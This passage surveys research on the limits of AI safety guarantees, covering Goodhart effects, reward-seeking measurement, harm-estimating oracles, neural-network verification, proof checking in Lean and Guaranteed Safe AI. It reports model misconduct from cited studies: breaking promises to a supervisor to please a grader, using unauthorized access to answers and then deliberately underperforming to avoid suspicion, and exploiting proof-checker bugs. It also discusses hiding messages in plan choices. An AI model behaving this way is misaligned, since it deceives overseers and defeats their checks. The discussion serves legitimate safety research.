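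Suppose the best possible classifier is wrong on 2% of new images and the best network of a given size is wrong on 3%. The network of that size that best fits the training data is wrong on 5%, and the one that training finds is wrong on 6%. The trained network's error rate is four percentage points higher than the best possible classifier's. One point comes from the network's limited size (approximation), two from the limited data (estimation) and one from the imperfect search (optimization). In practice none of the three is ever zero, so Maier and colleagues conclude that a trained model almost surely doesn't satisfy its objective.

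That conclusion is correct but barely weakens Kosoy's argument, which requires only that the learner come close to the best score. A theorem limiting the excess error to four points would be a useful performance guarantee. Their point about the objective itself is more serious. Even if a theorem limits the excess error measured by the objective, the learner can fall arbitrarily far short of the standard the designers had in mind.

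How bad this gets depends on how hard the system optimizes. By Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Suppose an AI picks the highest-scoring of a million plans, and each score is the plan's true value plus an unrelated error. If the values and the errors follow the same bell curve, on average half of the winner's lead over a typical plan reflects higher true value, so the choice is worthwhile. If a few of the errors are enormous, the winner is almost certainly a plan with one of those errors, and its true value is hardly better than average. It can be much worse than average if whatever inflates the score also does damage. In one case, an agent playing a boat-racing game circled endlessly to collect points instead of finishing the race.

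El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka proved results of this kind for particular families of probability distributions. Roughly, optimization stays useful if extreme true values are more common than extreme errors, and becomes useless or harmful as extreme errors become more common. Maier and colleagues regard the harmful case as a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because people can't write down what they want and so can't know how the errors are distributed. But not knowing the distribution isn't evidence that extreme errors are common enough to make optimization harmful.

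They recommend a firm limit on optimization, such as stopping training early or restricting the size of the model, although they think nobody can know in advance where optimization becomes dangerous. Kosoy's design has a limit that doesn't depend on knowing this. Taking the best of five likely human actions can make a disaster at most five times as likely as before, however the errors are distributed. But the AI can't do anything that the user would almost never have done.

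### How long would it take to agree?

An AI could also keep consulting people about what they want. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) studies how many messages this might take. A person and a robot face a task with D possible states, and each has a prior over them. They exchange messages until their estimates of some quantity, such as how good the outcome will be, differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

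Scott Aaronson had shown that if both start from the same prior, about 1/(δε²) messages are enough, however many states there are. Nayebi drops the shared prior, and the bound becomes

D + 1/(ε²δ²)

up to constant factors. With ε and δ both at 0.1, Aaronson's formula gives 1,000 messages. In Nayebi's, the second term is 10,000, but D is about a trillion for a task whose state consists of just 40 yes-or-no facts.

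An upper bound like this doesn't prove that agreement is hard, because a better method might exist. Nayebi adds a lower bound, which implies that agreement is hard for every method when there are exponentially many tasks or agents. These results assume perfectly rational participants with unlimited computing power, who know what kinds of information the others start with. For participants with limited computing power and noisy messages, Nayebi's bounds get exponentially worse.

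Nayebi describes the framework as a best case, but it is pessimistic in allowing the two priors to differ arbitrarily, since a model trained on human writing has much in common with the people it talks to. Like the hardness theorems for learning, the result only rules out a method that is efficient in every case, and the disagreements that matter in practice may be easier to resolve. Agreement also doesn't guarantee safety, since a robot can correctly estimate how much someone would dislike an outcome and still bring it about.

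### Models that follow the grader

In current training, the objective is often set by a grader, an automated process that scores the model's outputs. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model acts just like one that is trying to do what they want.

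To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, describing a world where the grader prefers one thing and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped, then gave both copies the same tasks. If the copies behave differently, the difference shows whose preference the model follows.

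Stating the preferences in the prompt works badly, because models may recognise a test. One model called a stated grader preference a trap and sided with the leadership. Describing only one authority at a time didn't work either. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read about a fictional EU law on coding style, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and followed it. The researchers checked the final method on short programming tasks, using three models each trained to please the grader, users or the leadership. It identified the authority the model was trained to please each time.

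They then applied it to several stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader on neutral matters such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. When the conflict was between two authorities other than the grader, the results changed comparatively little during training.

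In another test, the model had to choose between completing its task and keeping its promise to a supervisor that it would be honest. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewards task completion roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise for the early version and multiplied them by nearly 70 for the late version. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat on tests. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

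These experiments used implanted false beliefs, coding tasks and models without safety training, so they don't measure how often released products behave this way. But newer models provide some direct evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to a task's correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

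A proved bound on the grader's score would apply equally to a reward-seeking model and to one that shares its developers' aims. Even Byrnes's Lemma 1 might not rule out the reward-seeker, because its goal, a high score from the grader, closely matches the training objective. The bound also wouldn't cover work that no grader checks, where the reward-seeker has no score to seek.

Training on more varied tasks is the usual remedy when a model has learned the wrong rule, but it may make reward-seeking worse. A habit that earns reward in only one kind of task is reinforced only there, while working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in every kind. *Physics of RL*, a post on the mathematics of such training, finds in a toy model that reward-seeking can eventually dominate even if it starts out very rare, provided the training is diverse enough. On logarithmic scales, the boundary between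 initial rarity and diversity levels where reward-seeking dominates and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line, so if reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, multiplying the diversity by some fixed factor makes up for it.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, replaces such toy models with a general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it on several training set-ups and models. If such a framework can identify the pressures that favour reward-seeking, developers could change the training instead of penalising each bad result. That would be useful even without a guarantee, because it targets differences in aims that can't be detected from a score.

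### Bounding the harm directly

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a safeguard that does not depend on the agent performing well or having good aims. Before the agent acts, a separate system estimates the probability that the proposed action will cause a specified harm, and blocks the action if the estimate is too high.

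To estimate risk, Bengio and colleagues look for a cautious hypothesis about the world that is still plausible given the data, and use its estimate. Averaging over all hypotheses, weighted by their probability given the data, can greatly understate the risk. Suppose a hypothesis with 99% of the weight implies that a new drug is harmless, and one with 1% implies that it is always fatal. The average risk of death is 1%, but the real risk is either 0% or 100%.

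Their argument for data that need not be independent relies on a property of Bayes' rule. Let w be the weight of the true hypothesis before any data arrive. If the data really come from that hypothesis, the expected value of 1 divided by its current weight never increases. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, its weight never falls below δ·w. The system can then ignore every hypothesis whose weight is below δ·w and take the highest probability of harm that any remaining hypothesis assigns. With confidence 1 − δ, the real probability of harm is no higher than this figure at every step.

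With 10,000 equally weighted hypotheses and δ = 0.01, the system has to consider every hypothesis whose weight is at least one in a million, which may be manageable. But if the weights depend on program length, as in Solomonoff induction, and the true program is 1,000 bits long, the threshold is about 10^(−303). Some hypotheses fit all the data but predict that the next action will be a catastrophe. Their weights are far above the threshold, as they are for Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, so the system would have to block practically everything.

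So the guarantee is useful only if the prior gives the truth substantial weight and contains few plausible-looking disasters. The designers also need a lower bound on w, although they don't know which hypothesis is true. If the truth isn't among the hypotheses, the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem also limits the risk of only one action at a time. A risk of one in a million per action can add up to 1% over 10,000 actions, and after a million actions the sum reaches 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

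Exact Bayesian weights are also infeasible to compute for any rich set of hypotheses, so a practical system would use a neural network to approximate them. The proof doesn't cover the network's errors, and a capable agent that searches for actions the system will approve may find those whose risk the network underestimates. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation that aims to build a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals and could serve as this kind of safeguard. The plan assumes that a learner can discover the concepts needed to foresee new kinds of harm without planning its own thinking, which Byrnes disputes. If he is right, the proof that the safeguard works would need a Lemma 1 too.

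## Can the trained model be verified instead of the learning algorithm?

Byrnes's Lemma 1 concerns what happens during learning. After training, the model is a fixed set of numbers, and proving something about it doesn't require knowing how the learner found those numbers or what its goals are. Neural-network verification aims at such proofs. The user specifies a region of inputs and a set of acceptable outputs, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that every input in the region leads to an acceptable output. Unlike the result of a test on fresh cases, the proof doesn't depend on how often each input occurs, so it still holds under any distribution shift that stays inside the region.

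### A network with two neurons

Suppose a toy controller reads a sensor value x between −1 and 1 and applies a braking force of

y = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x)

ReLU, a common activation function, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The specification is that y never exceeds 0.6. Trying a thousand values of x wouldn't prove this, because y could exceed 0.6 at a value between them.

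The simplest method computes a range for each neuron. ReLU(x + 0.5) lies between 0 and 1.5, and ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, so y is at most 1.5. This bound is correct but too loose, because it combines the highest value of the first neuron, which requires x = 1, with the lowest value of the second, which requires x ≤ 0.

Linear bound propagation avoids some of this waste by bounding each neuron's output above and below with straight lines in x. On this range, ReLU(x + 0.5) is never above 0.75(x + 1), and ReLU(x) is never below 0.75x. Subtracting the second line from the first gives y ≤ 0.75, which is tighter but still not enough.

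The verifier then splits the problem into two cases, a technique called branch and bound. If x is at least 0, both neurons pass on their inputs unchanged, so y = (x + 0.5) − x = 0.5. If x is below 0, ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(x + 0.5) is less than 0.5. In both cases y is at most 0.5, which proves the specification. If the specification were y ≤ 0.4, the verifier would find a counterexample, such as x = 0.2.

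Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons could need up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90. Good verifiers split only where their bounds are too loose, but they can't always avoid this exponential growth, because deciding whether a ReLU network violates a specification is NP-complete.

### What verifiers can handle

Verifiers compete every year on a shared collection of networks. In the latest round, the main track had 3,373 cases involving 467 networks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A verifier earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing if it runs out of time. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound. A team at Stony Brook University built the second-place verifier, Vibecheck,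 in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code.

α,β-CROWN also won the year before. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, it settled 2,575 cases in the main track, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. So in 42% of the cases it settled, the network violated its specification. This doesn't show how often an ordinary network would pass, because the people who submit the cases select them. For one set of image classifiers, they removed the images that were easy to verify and those for which a standard attack had already found a violation.

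The networks in the competition have between about 100 and 138 million parameters. Some typical cases are:

| Network | Parameters | What the verifier tries to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice obeys a rule throughout a range of flight situations |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a box of sentence encodings gets the right label |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays right if every colour value changes by up to 1/255 |
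| Indoor object recognition | 0.5–7.4 million | The label stays right if the camera moves very slightly, for example by 0.01 mm |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays right if some or all pixels change slightly |

A trillion-parameter language model is about 7,000 times the size of VGG16 and 13 million times the size of the vision transformers, which are closer to it in design. These vision transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of ordinary images correctly. For larger networks, one of the competing tools can fall back on conformal prediction, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

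The regions are also small. A proof about VGG16 covers only slight changes to one photograph. The collision-avoidance proofs cover much more, because five numbers describe the whole flight situation and engineers can state what the advice should be. The sentence classifier shows how hard it is to do the same for language. A separate language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and the verifier checks only the small classifier that reads them. Kaulen and colleagues explain that each box contains the encodings of a sentence and some automatically generated variations. A paraphrase that nobody generated may fall outside the box. No one has a formula for the set of all answers that contain harmful medical advice, so a verifier for the language model itself would have no specification to check against.

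Verifiers can also produce wrong results. The organisers in 2025 counted 62 results in the main track that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, 55 of them from one tool whose method doesn't guarantee correct proofs. Rounding also caused problems because the same input could violate a specification on one computer and satisfy it on another. One remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a proof checker can confirm it. The methods in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2026) make such proofs 37–82% shorter and 30–88% faster to check.

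### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Branch and bound doesn't use any knowledge of what a network's neurons do. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), tried to shorten proofs by first working out how a model solves its task. Their main example was a one-layer transformer meant to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63.

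There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can prove the model's exact accuracy by trying them all. But the number of inputs grows exponentially with the length of the list. A shorter proof can use the model's mechanism, which is to attend more to larger numbers and copy the number that gets the most attention. Such a proof can group the lists by a few features, such as the largest and second-largest numbers, and check only the worst list in each group. With three such features there are at most 64^3, or about 262,000, groups.

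Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Checking every input proved an accuracy of over 99%. Strategies with about 64^3 cases still proved over 90%, while the best of the shorter ones proved only a little over 80%. The models' accuracy did not change, so the difference came entirely from the proofs. Shorter proofs required more understanding of how the models worked, and for a given proof length, a more faithful account of the mechanism gave a tighter bound.

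The main obstacle was noise in the weights that no explanation accounts for. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 contributions to the output, each either 0.01 or -0.01. If their signs are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total has a size of about 0.1. But a proof has to cover the case where they all have the same sign, which gives a total of size 1. Calculating the exact sum would avoid this overestimate, but the proof would no longer be short. In a network with many layers, the overestimates multiply, so even a good explanation of a large model may not yield a useful bound.

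### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, is looking for a method that would justify using the figure of 0.1. Christiano, Neyman and Xu set out the idea in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). A heuristic estimate treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection, then accounts for it.

Suppose a model causes a disaster only when three internal conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in 1,000. Treating the conditions as independent gives an estimated risk of one in a billion, which testers could confirm only by running billions of inputs. If someone then notices that two of the conditions always occur together, the estimate rises to one in a million. The method is attractive for rare failures because it can estimate their risk without running that many inputs, but the estimate isn't a guarantee. Unlike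 a proof, it could change by any amount if someone discovered another connection.

The results so far concern small or artificial networks. In 2024, Wu and Hilton compared several ways of estimating how often small transformers produce a rare output. Extrapolating from the models' internal activity, the approach closest to ARC's idea, did better than plain random sampling but worse than importance sampling, which looks for inputs that make the rare output more likely. By late 2025, ARC was concentrating on the narrower goal of estimating a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as random sampling can in the same computing time. Its progress was mostly on wide networks with random weights. Trained networks contain structure that the method has to find first. In early 2026, ARC published a collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters as an open challenge,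 since it could fully explain only the smallest.

### Programs that nobody can check

Several papers argue that verifying advanced AI is impossible in principle. Most rely on Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, illustrates the difficulty with a program that searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that isn't the sum of two primes. If it finds one, it opens a safe that it must never open. The program is harmless exactly if Goldbach's conjecture, which says that no such number exists, is true. An algorithm that correctly sorted all programs into safe and unsafe would settle this conjecture and countless others without any mathematical insight.

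Pérez-Acle's theorem states that if a gatekeeper approves programs only on finite, machine-checkable evidence and never approves an unsafe one, it fails to approve infinitely many safe ones. One of these, only slightly longer than the gatekeeper's own rules, searches for evidence of its own safety that the gatekeeper would accept, and opens the safe if it finds any. If such evidence existed, the program would find it and open the safe, so the gatekeeper would have approved an unsafe program. Hence no such evidence exists, and the program searches forever and does no harm.

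A time limit makes the question decidable, because the gatekeeper can run each program until the limit. But the gatekeeper can't always be faster than that. A program can run the gatekeeper on itself and then do the opposite of what the verdict predicts, so any verdict that arrives before time runs out is wrong.

The paper's title matches its theorem if "every" is read literally. Pérez-Acle says the result doesn't show that real agents fail, and measured how often ordinary programs cause the problem. Of 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% were unsafe. Watching each program for 8 steps missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones, depending on their length, but watching for 128 steps missed none. The hard cases are programs that someone constructs to defeat the checker. These results are reassuring about accidental faults, but much less so about code that a capable AI writes to get past the checker.

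### Claims that go beyond the theorems

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026), the claim is that no fixed verifier can certify all safe behaviour above a certain complexity, measured by K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints a record x. The theorem is that, for any reliable formal system and any large enough n, the system can't prove a statement of the form

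"x complies with the policy, and K(x) > n"

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the system could prove such statements for arbitrarily large n. Given n, a program could then go through all possible proofs until it found one showing K(x) > n for some x, and print that x. The program needs only a fixed number of bits plus about log n bits to state n, so for large n it is shorter than n bits. Since it prints x, this contradicts K(x) > n.

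The argument is correct, but it shows only that the statement about complexity can't be proved, whatever the policy is. Suppose a car must never exceed 50 km/h, and its log contains a million speeds drawn at random from 0 to 50. The log almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, and no formal system of ordinary size can prove that. Yet a computer can read the log once and prove that the car complied. Hasan's conclusion about certifying compliance therefore doesn't follow. Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output instead, but a program that checks such proofs is a fixed verifier, so the recommendation would also fail if the conclusion were true.

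In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that safe machine learning rests on a logical contradiction. Yao reasons that people use machine learning because they can't list all the rules, but that making it safe requires examples only such a list could supply. But people can judge examples without knowing a rule, as the papaya buyer does when she tastes a fruit. Yao also claims that verifying a policy's safety is coNP-complete, so proving that a policy has no violations is as hard as proving that an NP-complete puzzle has no solution. Verifying ReLU networks like those in the competition is also coNP-complete in general, yet α,β-CROWN proved 1,493 specifications there. Like the hardness theorems for learning, Yao's result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that a particular network is hard to verify.

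Another paper, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, uses theorems by Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in unpredictable ways. But people can often prove limits on behaviour that they can't predict. For example, a programmer can prove that a strong chess program makes only legal moves, even though nobody can foresee every move it will make.

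### Building a system that can be checked

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) replies that Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, while developers can choose which programs they build. The paper accepts that no verifier works for all AI systems, but points out that engineers can combine components with proved properties in ways that preserve those properties. They can build an unlimited number of systems this way, all of them safe by construction.

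They also recommend that every system be certain to stop. An ordinary neural network always stops because it does a fixed amount of computation for each input. A language model stops if its answer has a length limit. An agent that calls the model repeatedly may never stop unless a counter ends the run after a set number of steps. If a system always stops and its inputs have a maximum length, a computer can in principle check every input.

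This resolves the undecidability, but checking every input is still infeasible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 different prompts of 1,000 tokens. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a decidable property may be infeasible to check and that a machine can stop reliably without being aligned. They also suggest giving the system a utility function that penalizes running time more and more heavily. This is weaker than a counter because it makes the system stop only if the system pursues that utility function, and whether a trained model pursues the objective its designers set is part of what has to be proved.

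Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects to this reply in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. Trakhtenbrot's theorem (1950) shows that no algorithm can list all the statements that hold in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that nobody can certify safety across all finite hardware configurations, even if each one always stops. But he concedes that checking one fixed finite system is decidable, though possibly very slow, and a developer wants to deploy only one system. He also claims that, if P ≠ PSPACE, some of these checks cannot be done in sub-exponential time. That assumption rules out only polynomial-time methods, and the new algorithm for 3-SAT shows how large the gap between polynomial and sub-exponential time can be.

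The paper's more interesting theorem is about systems that rewrite themselves. If a rewriting rule makes at least some safe programs unsafe, and certain technical conditions hold, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next rewrite will preserve its safety status. Gumbau Mezquita infers that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. This doesn't follow, because a problem with no general solution can still have easy cases. For example, a program could print 4, rewrite itself to print 8, then 12, and so on. It never stops changing, but we can prove in one line that it will never print an odd number, even if the same rewriting rule would make some other program print one.

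Developers can use this by accepting an update only if it comes with a proof of safety and keeping the old version otherwise. They will then reject some safe updates. Pérez-Acle points out that Linux already handles certain small add-on programs this way, running only those that its verifier can prove safe. The number of safe updates rejected depends on how simple the approval rules are. In Pérez-Acle's experiments with tiny machines, a rule that approved only machines containing no forbidden operation accepted 72% of the safe machines with three internal states, but only 47% of those with five.

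Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, a trained model can in principle hide behaviour that no efficient test detects. This is another reason to control how a model is built instead of only examining it afterwards.

Making a human-level system checkable would mean either giving up ordinary training or using a small component with a proved property to restrict what a large, unproved network can do. Nobody has trained a frontier model with the requirement that a verifier be able to check it, so it is unknown how much less capable such a model would be. A small component is easier to verify, but it can enforce only rules that someone has been able to write down.

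## Can each output be verified instead?

A small component with a proved property can also check a network's outputs one at a time, so nobody has to prove anything about the network itself. For example, one multiplication confirms that 8,051 is 83 × 97, however the factors were found. A proof checker such as the Lean kernel does the same for mathematical proofs in general.

Suppose a model writes a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts. Its proofs are nearly worthless to a reader who has to find the correct one among 999 bad ones. If a checker rejects the bad ones, the reader only has to wait about 1,000 attempts for a correct proof. As long as the checker accepts only correct proofs, the model's unreliability causes delays rather than errors, and its aims don't matter. But there is no guarantee that the model will ever find a proof.

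### Which theorem did the computer check?

In October 2026 OpenAI gave a committee of five outside experts an AI-generated proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. This theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and the problem was to show that it makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. The proof came in a Lean version and an informal version. The informal version had 1,147 pages, according to *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026).

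A computer could check whether the Lean proof was valid, so the committee concentrated on whether the definitions and the theorem matched what physicists and mathematicians mean by them (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). The theorem that OpenAI first offered as a test was "a bit too weak" to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The committee also found that the proof didn't properly credit earlier work, which a proof checker would not detect.

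Even a short formal statement can easily be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives this attempt at stating Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. This mistake will at least be discovered, because a sound kernel will reject any attempted proof of a false statement.

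A mistake that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous. Suppose the author restricts the numbers to positive ones but types a instead of b, so the statement becomes aⁿ + aⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This is true and easy to prove, because the nth root of 2 is irrational. The kernel would accept the proof even if the author named the theorem "Fermat's Last Theorem".

Reading the statement can be a lot of work. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. According to Xena, the statement needs about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them AI-generated, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right. That makes sense for a classification, since a wrong definition would probably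 leave some group off the list and make the theorem false.

Safety specifications don't have this protection. Forgetting a requirement makes the specification easier to prove, so a successful proof is no evidence that the requirements are complete.

### A file compressor with a proof

Programs can carry proofs too. In early 2026 a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used library for compressing files, in Lean and proved that the new version was correct, as de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports. One of the main theorems is that

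decompress(compress(data)) = data

for all data smaller than one gigabyte. The number of such files has about 2.6 billion digits, so no amount of testing could cover them. By itself, though, the equation would also hold for a program that left every file unchanged. To show that the program really is a version of zlib, other proofs have to cover the steps of the compression format, and lean-zip, as the new version is called, includes such proofs.

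kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it. The author removed the theorems and documentation, so that nothing would reveal that the code was verified, and told a Claude agent to look for security flaws. In about 106 million runs on automatically generated inputs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find two bugs elsewhere.

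One bug was in the part that opens archives, which had no proofs. It read the size of a compressed file from the archive's header and tried to reserve that much memory. A 156-byte archive whose header gave a size of several exabytes crashed it. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the software that every Lean program needs to run. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. If n was the largest number that the computer could represent, the sum wrapped around to 23, so the program could write far more data than it had room for. The proofs about lean-zip assume that the runtime works, and this assumption was false.

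### Can a model fool the checker?

The kernel can also have bugs. *Lean4Lean* (2024), which describes a project to verify a Lean checker in Lean itself, notes that nobody reported a bug that let the kernel of the previous version, Lean 3, accept an invalid proof. But in July 2026, the developers of the current version fixed two such bugs within a week. A researcher found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes of Lean (2026).

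The second bug came to light when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple process on whole numbers. The kernel accepted the proof although it was invalid. The developers released a fix an hour after a bug report, according to the postmortem skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

Running a second, independently written checker helps because the two are unlikely to share a bug, but it isn't a complete defence. According to Lean's release notes, an independent checker called nanoda didn't have the second bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both that bug and a different one in nanoda.

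These failures matter more for AI than for human mathematicians, who rarely try to get invalid proofs past their own proof checker. A reward-seeking model gets the same score for exploiting a bug as for finding a proof. A kernel is still much harder to cheat than a set of tests, which a model can pass by handling only the tested cases. Once developers fix a bug in the kernel, no future proof can exploit it, and they can recheck the old proofs.

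### Guaranteed Safe AI

A theorem about file compression concerns only data and programs, but proving something about a power grid or a factory requires a mathematical description of it first. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a family of systems with three parts. A world model describes what might happen after each possible action. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier approves an action only if there is a proof that, according to the world model, the outcome will be acceptable, either with certainty or with a high enough probability. The AI proposing the action can be arbitrarily large and opaque.

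Suppose an AI helps to run a national grid. Gas plants are producing 3 gigawatts (GW), and the AI proposes cutting this to 1 GW for the next half-hour to save fuel. The world model contains these limits:

| Quantity | Range over the next half-hour |
|---|---|
| Demand | 29–31 GW |
| Wind power | 8–10 GW |
| Nuclear power and imports | 19–20 GW |
| Power available from batteries | 2 GW |

The specification is that the batteries must always be able to cover any shortfall. The shortfall is largest when demand is at its highest and the other sources are at their lowest, so the verifier has to check only that case:

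31 − (8 + 19 + 1) = 3 GW

This exceeds 2 GW, so the verifier rejects the proposal and returns the case as a counterexample. The AI then proposes running the gas plants at 2 GW. The largest shortfall is now 2 GW, which the batteries can just cover, so the verifier issues a certificate.

The certificate is a claim that there will be enough power for every combination of values in the table, not that the table is right. If a storm forces wind farms to shut down, wind power may fall below 8 GW, in which case the certificate no longer applies. The model also leaves out the transmission lines, so the power might exist but not reach the city that needs it.

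The specification also has a gap, because it prohibits only shortages. If demand is 29 GW while wind produces 10 GW and nuclear power and imports provide 20 GW, the approved plan generates 3 GW too much. A large surplus can force power stations to disconnect, so the plan may cause a blackout even though the proof is correct.

A certificate also doesn't show why the AI chose this plan. If 1,024 plans meet the specification, the choice among them can carry a hidden ten-bit message, for example to another copy of the AI. Nora Ammann, who worked with Dalrymple on these ideas, suggests requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The AI can then only give the one right answer or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. Where uniqueness is too strict a requirement, designers could limit how many solutions the AI can choose from.

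### Shorter horizons and a backup

A verifier this cautious can reject plans that would have worked. If every quantity in the table were in the middle of its range, the rejected plan would have drawn only 0.5 GW from the batteries. Ammann argues that designers can reduce this problem by verifying a shorter period and keeping a simpler controller as a backup. The verifier then has to prove only that the backup will still be able to take over safely after the next few steps.

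Say that every quantity is in the middle of its range now, and that the backup can return the gas plants to 3 GW within ten minutes. The AI wants to run them at 1 GW for five minutes before the next check, so the verifier has to consider the next 15 minutes. If demand can rise by at most 0.5 GW in that time, and wind power and the other supplies can each fall by at most 0.5 GW, the shortfall can't exceed

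0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 GW

The batteries can cover this if they have enough charge. Once gas output is back at 3 GW, the shortfall is at most 1 GW in the table's worst case. So the AI can safely use its cheaper plan for five minutes at a time, although the verifier couldn't approve it for a full half hour at a time. This works because the grid can return to a safe state. It wouldn't work for an AI that might publish a secret, because no backup controller could make the information secret again.

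Some certificates cover all future time. Suppose a controller adjusts the grid every second, so that a deviation of x hertz from the normal frequency becomes 0.8x plus a disturbance of at most 0.05 hertz. If the deviation is now at most 0.25 hertz, a second later it is at most 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.25 hertz, so it never leaves that range. Anyone given the number 0.25 can check this in one line. Finding a suitable range is much harder for a realistic grid. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann proposes training neural networks to find such certificates, which a small trusted program could then check.

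### Is a sound model of the world possible?

Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI mostly accept that verifiers work but doubt that anyone can supply a good enough world model. Andrew Dickson gives the example of proving that a DNA synthesis machine will never make anything dangerous. He argues that predicting how harmful a virus would be requires simulating an entire human body at the molecular level.

Ammann replies that a model can be sound without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is sound if the temperature does stay below 50, whatever its exact value. Such models can leave some quantities completely unspecified, as infra-Bayesian hypotheses do. For the DNA machine, she proposes checking every protein that a sequence encodes against every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair can help the virus enter a cell, the virus can't infect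 people. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which she accepts.

Her reply shows that Dickson asks for more precision than safety needs. But a proof would require a reliable upper limit on how strongly any two proteins can interact, and predictions that are usually right don't provide one. A virus that destroys crops would also pass the test, because it doesn't infect people. Another of Ammann's examples has a similar weakness. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but, as she points out, nobody has certified how large the simulation's errors can be.

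People are harder to model than proteins. Ammann proposes using Guaranteed Safe AI for systems that may be able to exploit human psychology, and another critic asked her what a sound approximation of human psychology would look like. A model in which a person may respond to any message in any way would be sound, but a verifier using it could never show that a message is harmless. To approve any message, the verifier needs a model that rules out some reactions, and no known theory of psychology can rule out a reaction for every person who might read the message.

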